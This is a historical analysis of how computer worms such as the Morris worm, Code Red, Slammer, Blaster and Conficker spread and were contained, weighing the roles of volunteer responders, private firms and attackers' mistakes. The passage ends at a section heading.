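# Private actors and luck in containing WannaCry, Conficker and other computer worms

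## How a worm spreads and where it can be stopped

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone having to open or run it. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) traces the word to 1982, when two researchers at Xerox PARC used it for harmless maintenance programs that moved around a local network. The first worm widely known for breaking into machines through security holes appeared in 1988 and infected several thousand of them. Some later worms infected hundreds of thousands.

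Governments and companies prepare for worm outbreaks, but people with no assigned role in those plans contained several of the worst. In May 2017 a researcher stopped the WannaCry worm by registering a single domain name, and in 2008 and 2009 a group of volunteers fought another worm, Conficker, by blocking the domain names it was about to use. How much these outcomes depended on preparation and how much on luck now matters beyond worms, because an emergency caused by AI systems might also depend on who happens to notice it and what that person can switch off. Answering the question for worms requires knowing how they spread, how fast they spread, and which of the things they rely on an outsider can take away.

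### One infection, step by step

Code Red, which spread in July 2001, is a good example because it was simple. It attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS program, which had a flaw that let outsiders make it do things its makers never intended. The security firm eEye found the flaw and published it on 18 June, and the worm appeared less than four weeks later. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reconstructed how it worked.

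An infected server started 99 parallel processes, each of which generated random internet addresses and tried to connect to them on port 80. A port is a numbered entrance through which a computer offers one particular service, and port 80 is the usual one for web pages. Most attempts failed, but when a vulnerable IIS server answered, the worm sent a request too long for the memory set aside to hold it, and the server ran the excess as instructions. This gave the server its own copy of the worm without anyone at either machine clicking on anything, and that copy started another 99 processes.

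A patch, a software update that removes the flaw, stops this sequence at entry because the overlong request no longer has any effect. It does not remove the worm from a machine that is already infected.

Unlike Code Red, much other malware needs further contact with its author after release. A botnet is a set of infected computers that one operator can command together. They fetch their instructions from a command-and-control server, which they commonly find by its domain name, a readable name such as example.com that the internet's directory translates into a numerical address. The operator can therefore move to a new server and keep the name, but defenders can also take over the name.

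### Why an hour matters

Epidemiologists have a standard equation for an infection that spreads by random contact, and it fits worms of this type well. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines already infected and β the rate of spread, that is, the number of new machines one infected machine reaches per unit of time at the very beginning, when almost every target is still free. Then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

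The factor *i* is there because every infected machine searches independently for others to infect. The factor (1 − *i*) is there because, as the worm spreads, more probes land on machines that already have it.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, β depends on the number of vulnerable machines, N, and the number of probes each infected machine sends per second, *r*. The older and still common form of internet address allows 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, so β = rN/2³². Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes per second. Roughly one probe in 12,000 finds a target, so an infected machine takes about twenty minutes to infect its first victim.

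Early on, *i* is tiny and (1 − *i*) is nearly 1. The equation shrinks to di/dt ≈ βi, whose solution is exponential growth, i(t) = i₀e^(βt), where i₀ is the share infected at the start. The doubling time T is the time at which e^(βT) = 2, which gives

T = ln 2/β ≈ 0.69/β

Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation to probes that one organisation recorded during the outbreak and got β = 1.8 per hour, hence a doubling time of about 23 minutes. (Other estimates for Code Red run to 37 minutes. The exact figure matters less than the shape of the curve.)

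If someone halts the spread *k* doublings earlier, the number infected is smaller by a factor of e^(βkT), which equals 2^k. The table shows this effect for one initial infection, 360,000 vulnerable machines and β = 1.8 per hour.

| Doubling times elapsed | Time since release | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 h 56 min | 32 |
| 10 | 3 h 51 min | about 1,000 |
| 15 | 5 h 47 min | about 30,000 |
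| 20 | 7 h 42 min | about 268,000 |
| 25 | 9 h 38 min | about 356,000 |

Stopping the worm after ten doubling times rather than fifteen cuts the number of infected machines from 30,000 to 1,000, close to the predicted factor of 2⁵ = 32. Stopping it after twenty rather than twenty-five also gains two hours, but saves only a quarter of the machines. An intervention prevents many infections while the outbreak is small and hardly any once the worm has run out of targets, so a claim that somebody "stopped" a worm means little unless we know how far the worm had already spread.

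The model treats the number of vulnerable machines as fixed, though owners patch and unplug them. It also describes an average outbreak. Real outbreaks vary because a worm that by luck hits a few good targets in its first minutes stays ahead from then on. In a hundred simulated outbreaks, Moore and colleagues found that the worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but 80 percent at the 95th percentile.

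Patching reduces N and therefore β in the equation. When Code Red began spreading again on 1 August 2001, Staniford and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.7 per hour, which lengthened the doubling time to an hour. They inferred that a little under 40 percent as many servers were vulnerable as before.

A worm can spread too fast for people to respond. Slammer, released in January 2003, fitted into a single packet of data and could send copies of itself without waiting for replies. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

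### Chokepoints and who holds them

A chokepoint is a single thing whose removal stops or slows a whole outbreak. A worm has five possible chokepoints: the flaw, the network port, the domain, the server and the worm's own code.

Closing the flaw is the most thorough remedy and usually the slowest. The company that wrote the software has to produce a patch, and then every owner of a machine has to install it. Moore and colleagues report that during Code Red it took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most of the affected machines, and thousands remained unpatched after six weeks. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines even though Microsoft had a patch for the flaw it exploited before that flaw became public in July 2002, half a year before the worm appeared.

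Companies can block a port at the edge of their own networks, and internet providers can block it on the networks in between. This takes minutes, but whether it is practical depends on what else uses the port. Slammer travelled through port 1434, which little important traffic needed, and many sites were filtering it within an hour. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) points out that blocking port 80, which carries web traffic, might have done more harm than the worm. It also reports that the filters relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, since almost every vulnerable machine was already infected by then.

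A filter's location matters as much as its timing. *Internet Quarantine* simulated a filter that recognised a worm like Code Red, and found that it held infections below 1 percent if it reached every machine within two hours. For a worm probing a hundred times faster, the filter had to reach every machine within two minutes. Because universal coverage is unrealistic, the paper also simulated partial coverage. With filters at the edge of customer networks in three quarters of the internet's separately run networks, the worm still infected more than a quarter of its targets in a day. With filters at the forty largest internet providers, it infected under 5 percent. The ten largest alone sat on almost 90 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, and they are few enough to contact by telephone.

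Registering a domain name involves several parties, according to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. A person who wants a name (the registrant) asks a retailer (the registrar), which checks that the name is available and passes the request to the registry, the organisation that keeps the master database for a whole ending such as .com or .org. Verisign, a company, runs the registry for .com. Anyone can buy an unregistered name for a small fee, including one that a worm's author wrote into the code but did not register. If the attacker already owns the name, defenders need the registrar or the registry to act. *Am I Sending Traffic to a "Sinkhole"?* (Ullrich, 2013) describes registrars agreeing to redirect malicious names, and Microsoft seeking court orders to take them over. Some malware makes this harder by computing a new list of names every day, so defenders must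 register or block names in advance across many registries.

Once defenders control a domain name, they usually point it at a sinkhole, a server they run, so that infected machines connect to it instead of the attacker's server. This cuts the attacker off and produces a list of victims. Each entry includes a time, an internet address, a network, a country and the name of the malware, according to *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022), a guide from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that runs sinkholes. A national response team looks up who owns the address and passes the warning on. Much of this work is unofficial. The volunteer project abuse.ch reports in *Sinkholes and Internet Hygiene* that it sinkholed more than 50,000 domains in six years.

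The command-and-control server usually belongs to a hosting company, or to an unsuspecting business whose machine the attacker has broken into. The hosting company can shut the server down, and the state can also act if the machine is in its territory. In December 2024, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, the German government seized and sinkholed the servers behind BADBOX, a botnet of infected consumer devices. The FBI went further in August 2023 and deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers under a court order, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. But such operations need investigators and a judge, and a fast worm spreads before either can act. Seizing a server also wouldn't have helped against Code Red or Slammer, which had no command-and-control server.

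The last place to stop a worm is its own code. After release, nobody, including the author, can recall or edit the code unless it has a channel for updates. But anyone with a copy and enough skill can read it, and sometimes they find a kill switch, which is a condition that makes the code stop running when met, whether or not the author intended it to be used that way. Code Red had a timer that halted its spread at midnight, Greenwich time. The timer did little good, because the worm had already reached most of the servers it was going to reach, and machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it until it was due to start again in August. A condition that depends on something outside the infected machine, such as whether a certain domain exists, is far more useful to defenders because they may be able to meet it themselves.

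Of these measures, only the patch fixes the flaw, and it does not clean machines that are already infected. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its 2013 guide to malware incidents that stopping the spread does not necessarily prevent further damage to infected machines. Some malware, for example, overwrites the disk when it loses its connection. Remediation, which means cleaning the machines and closing the flaw, is a separate job from stopping the spread. It falls to thousands of different owners and can continue for years after the emergency.

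Software companies, internet providers, registries, registrars and hosting firms own nearly everything on this list, and the skill to analyze malicious code is spread among security firms, universities and hobbyists. A government can order, ask or pay them to act, but it can seldom act itself within the first few hours. Private actors are therefore involved in the response to every major outbreak. Their involvement alone doesn't show that something went wrong, but it is unclear whether anyone had arranged for it in advance.

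### Luck, and how to test for it

Luck here means the part of an outcome that depended on something no responder had arranged. It covers three things that people tend to conflate when they describe famous outbreaks.

The plainest kind of luck is a mistake by the attacker. The first version of Code Red, released on 13 July 2001, started its random number generator from a fixed value, so every new copy tried the same addresses in the same order. As a result, this version spread linearly instead of exponentially and never got far.

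A capable helper who happens to be present is a different kind of luck from an attacker's error. The attacker may have made no error, or one that would have gone unnoticed if a particular person had not been awake, able to read the code, and willing to act without being asked. An analyst whose employer keeps a team on call for outbreaks does not count as luck, because somebody arranged for that help.

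Favourable timing is a separate factor, and the growth model gives an estimate of its effect. At Code Red's early growth rate, a head start of one hour cuts the number of infected machines to about a sixth. An hour made no difference against Slammer, which spread much faster.

Attackers also sometimes show restraint. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, and it would probably have done far more harm if it had. This luck limited the damage but did not contain the worm.

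How much a containment owed to luck depends on what would have happened without the lucky event and whether anyone had prepared for that. If a second researcher was an hour behind the first, the first one's presence saved an hour, and the worm's doubling time can be used to estimate how many more machines would have been infected in that hour. If a working plan was ready, luck saved people little more than some trouble. Containment depended on luck only where the alternative was bad and nobody was ready for it.

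The effect of a lucky mistake usually has to be guessed, but Code Red came in two almost identical versions, one with the mistake and one without. A faulty random number generator limited the first version's spread. The second, with the generator repaired, appeared on 19 July and infected close to 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. The flaw it exploited had been public for a month, and administrators who blocked port 80 by hand protected parts of the internet but did not halt the worm. The worm author's mistake was therefore entirely a matter of luck, and it delayed the larger outbreak by six days without preventing it.

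## 1988 to 2004: early worms, volunteer responders and attackers' mistakes

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm with a serious mistake in it, as the author of Code Red later did. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, and no organisation was in charge of its security. By 2003 the United States had standing teams to deal with such emergencies, but the big worms of 2001 and 2003 did less harm than they might have largely because of their authors' choices and errors.

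### The Morris worm, 1988

The Morris worm could enter a machine in several ways. Sendmail, a program that delivers email, had a testing mode that let a stranger send it a program in place of a message, and some manufacturers shipped it with that mode switched on. Finger, a program that gives out information about a computer's users, mishandled overlong requests, a flaw of the same kind that Code Red later exploited. The worm also guessed passwords, using variations on each user's name and a built-in list of 432 words, and then tried them on other machines where the same people had accounts. Once inside, it ran a short program that fetched the rest of the worm. The worm worked on only two makes of computer, VAX and Sun-3, but universities and laboratories owned many of both.

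Cornell's mail logs suggest that the worm started just after 5 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November. The responders met six days later to compare notes, and the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) combines their accounts into a timeline. It lists more than 15 infected machines at 1 a.m. and about 1,000 at 4 a.m. If both figures cover the same kind of machine, which is not certain, infections doubled roughly every half hour, about as fast as Code Red's.

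Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

People noticed the worm within hours because of a bug. Each new copy was supposed to check whether the machine already had one, in which case one of the two would quit. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) explains that this seldom worked because the check failed if several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other or if the machine was slow to answer. Extra copies slowed the machine further, which made the next check more likely to fail. Even a copy that was set to quit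 worked through a long list of attacks before doing so. Computers slowed to a halt, and their users looked for the cause. Experts told GAO that a slightly better program could have stayed hidden for weeks while it altered files.

Keith Bostic, a programmer at the University of California, Berkeley, posted the first repair at 5:58 on Thursday morning. It closed the hole in sendmail and advised administrators to rename the compiler, which the worm needed to assemble itself. Renaming the compiler also protected against routes into the machine that Bostic did not yet know about. A Berkeley colleague worked out the finger attack at around 8 a.m. and emailed another colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. That evening an engineer at MIT saw the worm on a machine whose sendmail was safe, running under a user name that only finger used on that machine. Bostic posted a repaired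 finger program at 10:18 p.m., about 29 hours after the worm's release.

Nobody yet knew whether the worm had left something destructive behind, so teams at MIT and Berkeley spent Thursday night decompiling it, or turning its machine code back into a form programmers can read. The MIT group divided the worm's routines among its members. It also ran a live copy on a workstation cut off from the rest of the network, while a second workstation recorded the traffic. *With Microscope and Tweezers* describes the two universities swapping code at 5:45 a.m., after the MIT callers had some trouble convincing the person who answered Berkeley's telephone that they were not the attacker. By nine both teams had finished. They found that the worm contained no time bomb and destroyed no data. It also had a weakness that amounted to a kill switch. Creating a directory called "sh" in the right place stopped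 the worm from spreading through that machine. This took one short command, which administrators had to type on every computer.

By Friday evening most sites were clean. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, credited this to an "old boy network" of computer scientists and gave government staff no credit. Nearly everyone on the MIT team belonged to a volunteer student computing group. Universities and laboratories bore the cost, mostly in staff time. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory spent about 500 hours, and the cost at Lawrence Livermore, a government weapons laboratory, was an estimated $100,000.

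Berkeley was lucky that a Unix workshop that week had brought in experts from out of town who helped. This probably saved only hours of work, since MIT decompiled the worm without those visitors and Bostic's first repair came before the decompiling. The bug that revealed the worm was a far more important piece of luck. Without it, the same experts might not have started looking for days, and nobody had a plan for finding a quiet worm.

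Responders also had bad luck. Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning with three instructions for blocking the worm. One concerned finger, which no responder had yet identified as a way in. But many sites had shut down their email in response to the attack, and a relay on the message's route was out of service for most of the crisis, so the warning did not reach MIT until Saturday.

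### A standing team

The experts had coped, but they had wasted much effort. GAO found that users did not know whom to tell about the worm and that no procedures existed for such an emergency. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, received conflicting advice about repairs and had no Unix specialist to evaluate it. Participants at the 8 November meeting asked for a coordination centre reachable at any hour, a response team, and an emergency channel that did not depend on the network under attack.

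They got the first two quickly, partly by chance. At DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, William Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute on 14 November, and the two agreed to base a team there. The institute is a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, in December.

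CERT was meant to support the volunteers, not replace them. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough in-house expertise for so many kinds of computer, so the centre would coordinate outside experts and build up a list of people to call. DeHart (1989), writing from the institute, described its mission as supplementing the way "informally organized experts" already handled emergencies. This role did not give CERT the power to patch or disconnect anyone's machine. *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* (National Academies Press) reports that several other teams offering 24-hour service followed.

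The meeting had also raised two harder problems. Administrators who received a repair by email could not tell whether it was safe, or even whether it came from the person named on it. Someone who issued a repair in good faith might also be liable if it did damage, so the participants wanted a Good Samaritan exemption. Both problems arose again in 2003, when somebody used a worm to deliver a patch.

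### Code Red, 2001

Code Red's faulty first version gave defenders six days, as the comparison of its two versions showed. What did they do with them?

Moore, Shannon and Brown report in *Code-Red* that two employees of the security firm eEye, Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret, received records of the first attacks on 13 July and worked through the night to analyse the worm. The firm published its analysis on 17 July, two days before the repaired version broke out. The analysis applied to both versions, since they differed only in how they started their random number generators. Defenders therefore knew in advance that infected machines would stop spreading the worm on the 20th of the month and start flooding the White House website with traffic.

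The repaired version was enormous by the standards of the time. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, measured it by watching a block of unused addresses that made up about 1/256 of the internet. No computer has a legitimate reason to contact an address where there is nothing, so a machine trying to open web connections there was probably infected. They counted 359,104 such machines in about 13 hours, with more than 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. (Counts of this kind are sound for about a day. Over two weeks in August the same method turned up two million addresses, but never more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes, because many providers give a customer a new address at each connection.)

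If all those machines had flooded the White House site, they would probably have knocked it offline. But the worm's author had coded the target as a numerical address instead of a domain name. The site's operators moved it to a new address, and the domain name system sent ordinary visitors there while infected machines kept trying the old one. The author had also helped the defenders by making each machine check that a web server was answering at the target before it attacked. No server answered at the old address, so most machines never sent the flood.

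The attack failed because the worm's author made a careless choice, which eEye, a private firm, found in time because of an earlier mistake by the same author. The outcome depended on skill as well as luck, since eEye had discovered the underlying flaw itself and employed people who could read the code. Other firms could have done the same analysis, perhaps a day or two later. But if the worm had named the site by its domain name, moving the site would have achieved nothing. The operators would have had to take down the name or find enough capacity to absorb the traffic.

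Owners of vulnerable machines made much less use of the warning. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of the infected machines every day. The share that had been patched rose by only 1.5 percentage points a day in the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return on 1 August. It rose from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm started spreading again. Many owners probably did not know that the news concerned them. The number of infected machines rose at the start of the working day and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers running a web server their users did not know about. Some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch, and even Microsoft's update site was infected for a time.

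Moore and Shannon concluded that "luck, rather than proactive diligence" kept the internet stable. They also noted that the worm could easily have erased the disks of the machines it reached.

### Slammer, 2003

No earlier version of Slammer had warned its victims. The worm began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, about half past midnight in New York, and attacked machines running Microsoft's database software.

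Slammer could spread faster than Code Red because it was only 376 bytes long and did not have to wait for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a response, so its many parallel processes were idle most of the time, and an infected machine made only about eleven attempts a second. A machine infected with Slammer could send out copies as fast as its connection would carry them. According to Moore and colleagues, the average in the early phase was about 4,000 copies a second, and the fastest machine they observed sent 26,000.

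People could not have responded before Slammer spread. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one machine becomes 1,000 in about 85 seconds and 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. (The real worm took longer to reach its last victims, because within three minutes its own traffic was clogging the networks it travelled on.) To hold it to 1,000 machines, network operators around the world, most of whom were in bed or off duty, would have had to spot the strange traffic, work out which port it used and install a filter in less than a minute and a half. Many did block the port within an hour, on their own initiative and at their own expense, which was fast by ordinary standards but more than 400 times as long as Slammer took to double.

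Only a defence already in place could have helped, such as the patch Microsoft had issued six months earlier or a system that detected and blocked worms automatically. Moore and colleagues argued for an automatic system.

Slammer's random number generator, like Code Red's, was faulty. It had two errors, which meant that any one copy of the worm could reach only part of the internet. Code Red had been crippled by its faulty generator, but the errors made almost no difference to Slammer because each copy started from a different point and together they covered every address. The errors mainly made it harder for researchers to compile a list of infected machines. Whether an attacker's mistake helps defenders depends on its effect on the worm's spread, which they can't control.

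Slammer's damage was limited because its author included nothing destructive. Its traffic alone disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network. The traffic also exposed the worm, just as excessive activity had exposed the Morris worm. Moore and colleagues estimate that if Slammer had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and some infected machines might never have been found.

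### Blaster and Welchia, 2003

Blaster appeared on Monday 11 August 2003. It entered Windows 2000 and Windows XP machines through a flaw in the service that lets programs on different computers call each other, then made each machine download the worm from the machine that had attacked it. Microsoft had released a patch less than four weeks before. Blaster was far slower than Slammer, taking hours to spread widely. It was also easy to notice, because it had to guess which version of Windows it was attacking, and a wrong guess often crashed the machine or forced it to restart.

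The worm was also programmed to make infected machines flood windowsupdate.com from Saturday 16 August, apparently to cut Windows users off from the patch. This time the author had targeted a domain name, so moving the site to a new numerical address would not have worked. But windowsupdate.com only redirected visitors to a longer address on microsoft.com, and Windows itself used the longer one. Microsoft removed the short name from the domain name system before the attack began. Infected machines that looked it up got no address to flood, and the real update service kept running.

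Microsoft, the intended victim, owned the address the worm was set to attack and could shut it down without anyone's permission. It was lucky that the worm's author had picked the wrong address. Shutting down the real one would have caused the outage the attacker wanted, so Microsoft would have had to withstand the flood of traffic. A company of its size might well have managed that, so the error may have saved it a hard week rather than a disaster.

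Microsoft's move protected the update service but left Blaster on the infected machines. On 18 August someone who has never been identified tried to clean those machines by releasing another worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi. It entered through the same flaw as Blaster or through a second one in Microsoft's web server, then deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

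Before attacking an address, Welchia sent a short signal to check whether a machine was there, and infected computers sent so many of these signals that they overloaded the networks around them. The worm disrupted check-in at Air Canada and slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September it caused a several-hour outage of the State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

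There is a respectable argument for releasing a program that travels to vulnerable machines and repairs them. An unpatched machine endangers other people's machines, and owners can leave a known hole open for weeks. The Code Red survey found that on 14 August 2001, nearly four weeks after that outbreak, 66 percent of the infected machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, but only 13 percent of those in China did. Warnings do not reach people who don't know they are running the software. A repair program does not depend on the owner reading English or watching the news.

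But a counter-worm is a poor way to deliver that help. In the growth model, one that enters through the same hole and searches for targets in the same way spreads at about the same rate as the original, but it starts well behind because somebody has to write it first. Welchia came a week after Blaster, so it could clean up infections and close holes that were still open, but it was too late to prevent the main outbreak. A counter-worm would not have helped against a worm like Slammer either, because Slammer did its harm through traffic and a second worm would have added more traffic.

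Welchia was also hard to control. Officials of one large computer manufacturer told GAO in 1989 that fixing a flaw meant distributing about twelve different patches for the company's various machines and versions, and screening them carefully in case they opened new holes. Welchia's author, by contrast, could not test the fix on the machines that would receive it, could not recall it, and did not know which machines were doing something that a sudden restart would ruin. The owners could not tell a helpful intruder from a hostile one. Much of the harm was to people who had no infected computers but shared a network with someone who did.

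Nobody had assigned Bostic to write the 1988 repairs either, but administrators could read them, ask a colleague about them, and decline to install them. Whether administrators can refuse help seems a better test of its acceptability than whether the helper has an official role. Allowing refusal does leave negligent owners' machines unrepaired, and nobody found a good solution to that problem in this period.

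### What the response teams could not reach

CERT was a sensible solution to the problem of 1988, when the people who could fix the worm struggled to find one another. By 2001 experts could find each other easily, but hundreds of thousands of owners had not installed a patch, and a coordinating body could only urge them to do so. With Slammer there was no time to coordinate. Response teams could still speed up analysis and cleaning, but they could not make up for so many unpatched computers, so the damage depended heavily on what each worm's author had got wrong or left out.

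Relying on such mistakes was risky because worm authors can correct them. Whoever wrote Code Red fixed its random number generator within a week but left the fixed address unchanged. Moore and Shannon warned at the time against expecting such weaknesses in future attacks. Two years later, Blaster's author used a domain name instead of a fixed address, but chose the name carelessly.

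## Conficker, 2008 to 2009: the contest over domain names

Blaster's author wrote a single domain name into the worm, and Microsoft disarmed the attack by withdrawing that name. Conficker's author, who may have been several people, avoided this weakness by making each infected machine compute 250 new domain names a day, from November 2008, and look for instructions at all of them. Security researchers and registries responded by taking the names before the author could, and the author twice changed the worm to get around this.

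### Version A and its daily list

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the Windows service that shares files and printers. An attacker could run their own code on a computer by sending this service a malformed file path through port 445. Microsoft usually issued patches on the second Tuesday of the month, but it released this one without waiting because working attack code already existed. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) mentions reports that hackers in China were selling the attack code for $37.80.

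Version A started spreading on 20 November, four weeks after the patch. For most of that day, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed a set of addresses monitored by SRI International, the research institute where Porras's team worked. This was barely more than the usual background from older malware. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

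The worm's author wanted a botnet, and a botnet's weak point is the place where its machines fetch instructions. A domain generation algorithm computes a new list of domain names each day, so defenders can't cut off those instructions by blocking a single name. The security firm Symantec describes the technique as botnet operators' response to defenders blocking fixed names.

Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, set out how Conficker's algorithm worked. An infected machine first found out the date, normally by contacting a large website such as Google or Baidu and reading the date stamp on the reply. It put the date into a formula,

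seed = t × c₁/c₂ + c₃

where t is the date expressed as a number and the three constants are part of the worm's code. The seed started a random number generator, which is really a fixed calculation whose results look random. Two machines that start from the same seed get the same numbers in the same order. The worm used one number to choose the length of a name, the next few to choose its letters, and another to choose an ending from .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. It repeated this 250 times. A shared seed had crippled the first version of Code Red, whose copies all searched the same addresses, but Conficker's author used one on purpose. Every machine with version A had the same list on the same day without having to communicate with any other.

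The worm's author could run the same code, pick one name from the list for a future day, and register it. SecurityWeek points out that this cost a few dollars and was enough to send an update to the whole botnet.

But anyone with a copy of the worm could also compute the list for any future date. Several groups of researchers worked out the algorithm with little trouble. Porras's team found that it could get the names without working out the algorithm. According to The Washington Post's *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* (2009), the team moved the clock forward on test machines it had deliberately infected and recorded which domains they looked for.

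A predictable list would normally let a stranger register a name and take over the botnet. The author prevented this by signing updates. Signing a file meant computing a 512-bit number M from its contents, in such a way that any change to the file would change M, and then using a secret key d to compute a signature S:

S = Mᵈ mod N

Each infected machine carried two public numbers, N and e, and recovered M from the signature S by computing Sᵉ mod N. It ran the file only if M matched the contents. Making a valid signature required the secret number d, which only the author had and nobody could practically work out from N and e. Defenders who owned a Conficker domain could therefore keep the author from using it and count the machines that contacted it, but they could not order those machines to delete the worm.

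The author was less careful elsewhere. Version A downloaded a file from a company called MaxMind to match internet addresses to countries, and its spread suffered when that file became unavailable. The author built a copy into the next version but left another mistake uncorrected. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) points out that versions A and B could search only about a quarter of all internet addresses. Slammer's copies had made up for a similar fault by covering different addresses, but Conficker's copies seem to have shared the same gap. This was lucky, and it probably kept a very large outbreak from being even larger.

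### Taking the names first

Only weeks before Conficker appeared, defenders had tried to register the domains a botnet would use next. Srizbi, one of the largest botnets of its time, sent spam on instructions from servers at a hosting company called McColo, until it lost those servers in November 2008. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, a set of slides from 2009, explains that Srizbi's machines then started computing domain names. The security firm FireEye worked out the algorithm and registered the names before Srizbi's operators could. This defensive registration worked for about two weeks, but then FireEye ran short of money and stopped, and the operators took back their botnet.

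Srizbi showed that the method worked, but also that defenders have to pay for it every day, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. This defence delays the attacker, which is useful only if somebody cleans the infected machines in the meantime.

Version B of Conficker appeared on 29 December 2008. It could spread on USB drives and by trying more than 240 common passwords on other computers in the same network, and it shut down antivirus programs. It also added three domain endings (.cc, .cn and .ws) and used different constants to generate its 250 domain names a day. These names did not overlap with version A's, so defenders now had 500 a day to claim.

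At first, defenders bought the domain names. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a longer ICANN report with the same title as the slides, describes a small firm called Support Intelligence registering 500 a day at its own expense. In February 2009 the registries, working with a coalition that became known as the Conficker Working Group, began blocking the names in their own databases so that the worm's author could not register them. Researchers computed the lists of names, and the coalition pointed many of them at sinkholes. When the coalition announced itself on 12 February, it held every name the worm was due to use in the next ten days. According to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), the worm's operators had registered some earlier domains before the coalition could.

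Some of the domain names that Conficker generated were already registered. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the airline's website by contacting it for instructions. Southwest redirected the domain to one of the coalition's sinkholes. The coalition had to investigate each registered name, because the owner might be a company such as Southwest, a researcher or Conficker's author.

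Four days after the announcement, Porras's team received a modified version B, which it called B++. The author had altered only three of version B's 297 routines but had added about 39 new ones. The additions let the author send a signed program directly to an infected machine from any internet address. Porras and colleagues thought this might be a response to the blocking, though it might simply have been a more efficient way to deliver updates.

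### Version C and the March slips

The next version began spreading at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 4 March 2009, according to *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009). A coalition member noticed it when a bait computer already infected with version B received a new file. The paper calls the new version C, while Microsoft calls it D.

Version C computed 50,000 names a day under 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. (The Rendon Group also gives the number of endings as 116.) Each machine tried 500 of the names at random, then waited 24 hours before trying again. The names were also shorter, at four to nine letters, so 150 to 200 of them a day matched existing domains.

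| Version | Began spreading or first seen | Names computed per day | Endings | Names each machine tried | Main way to update without a domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | 250 | None of importance |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | 250 | A newer copy from another infected machine |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250 | 8 | 250 | A signed program sent from any address |
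| C | 4 March 2009 | 50,000 | 110 | 500 | Peer-to-peer exchange |

The peer-to-peer exchange was the more dangerous addition. Machines with version C searched the internet for one another. When two connected, they compared the version numbers of their latest updates, and the machine with the newer update sent it to the other. The receiving machine checked the signature and then offered the update to the next machine it contacted. The author could start this process from a single computer, without using a domain. Version C used its domain list only if the peer-to-peer part failed to start or had no update to share. Some members of the coalition suspected that the 50,000 names were mainly a decoy to keep them busy.

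Version C ran on machines that had carried version B, so its growth depended on the author getting updates through. A small number of machines upgraded on 5 March. On 10 and 17 March the coalition failed to secure two version B domains, and more machines upgraded. The Rendon Group blames human error by volunteers, including mistakes in generating the domain lists. It says the volunteers often had full-time jobs and little time to check.

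The narrative in the Rendon Group's report describes two missed domains as the only known slips, but the chapter on lessons gives the number as three, without explaining the difference. The upgrades of 5 March came before both of the dated slips, so a third missed domain may have made those upgrades possible.

Altogether nearly a million machines moved to version C. CAIDA, a research group that monitors unused internet addresses, saw the number of machines sending version C's peer-to-peer signals peak on 17 March and then slowly fall, which fits the date of the last slip. Two days later a member of the coalition wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c". This was too pessimistic about version A. In September Porras and colleagues reported that, as far as they knew, no version A machine had been able to upgrade, though many version B machines had.

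### What one missed name could do

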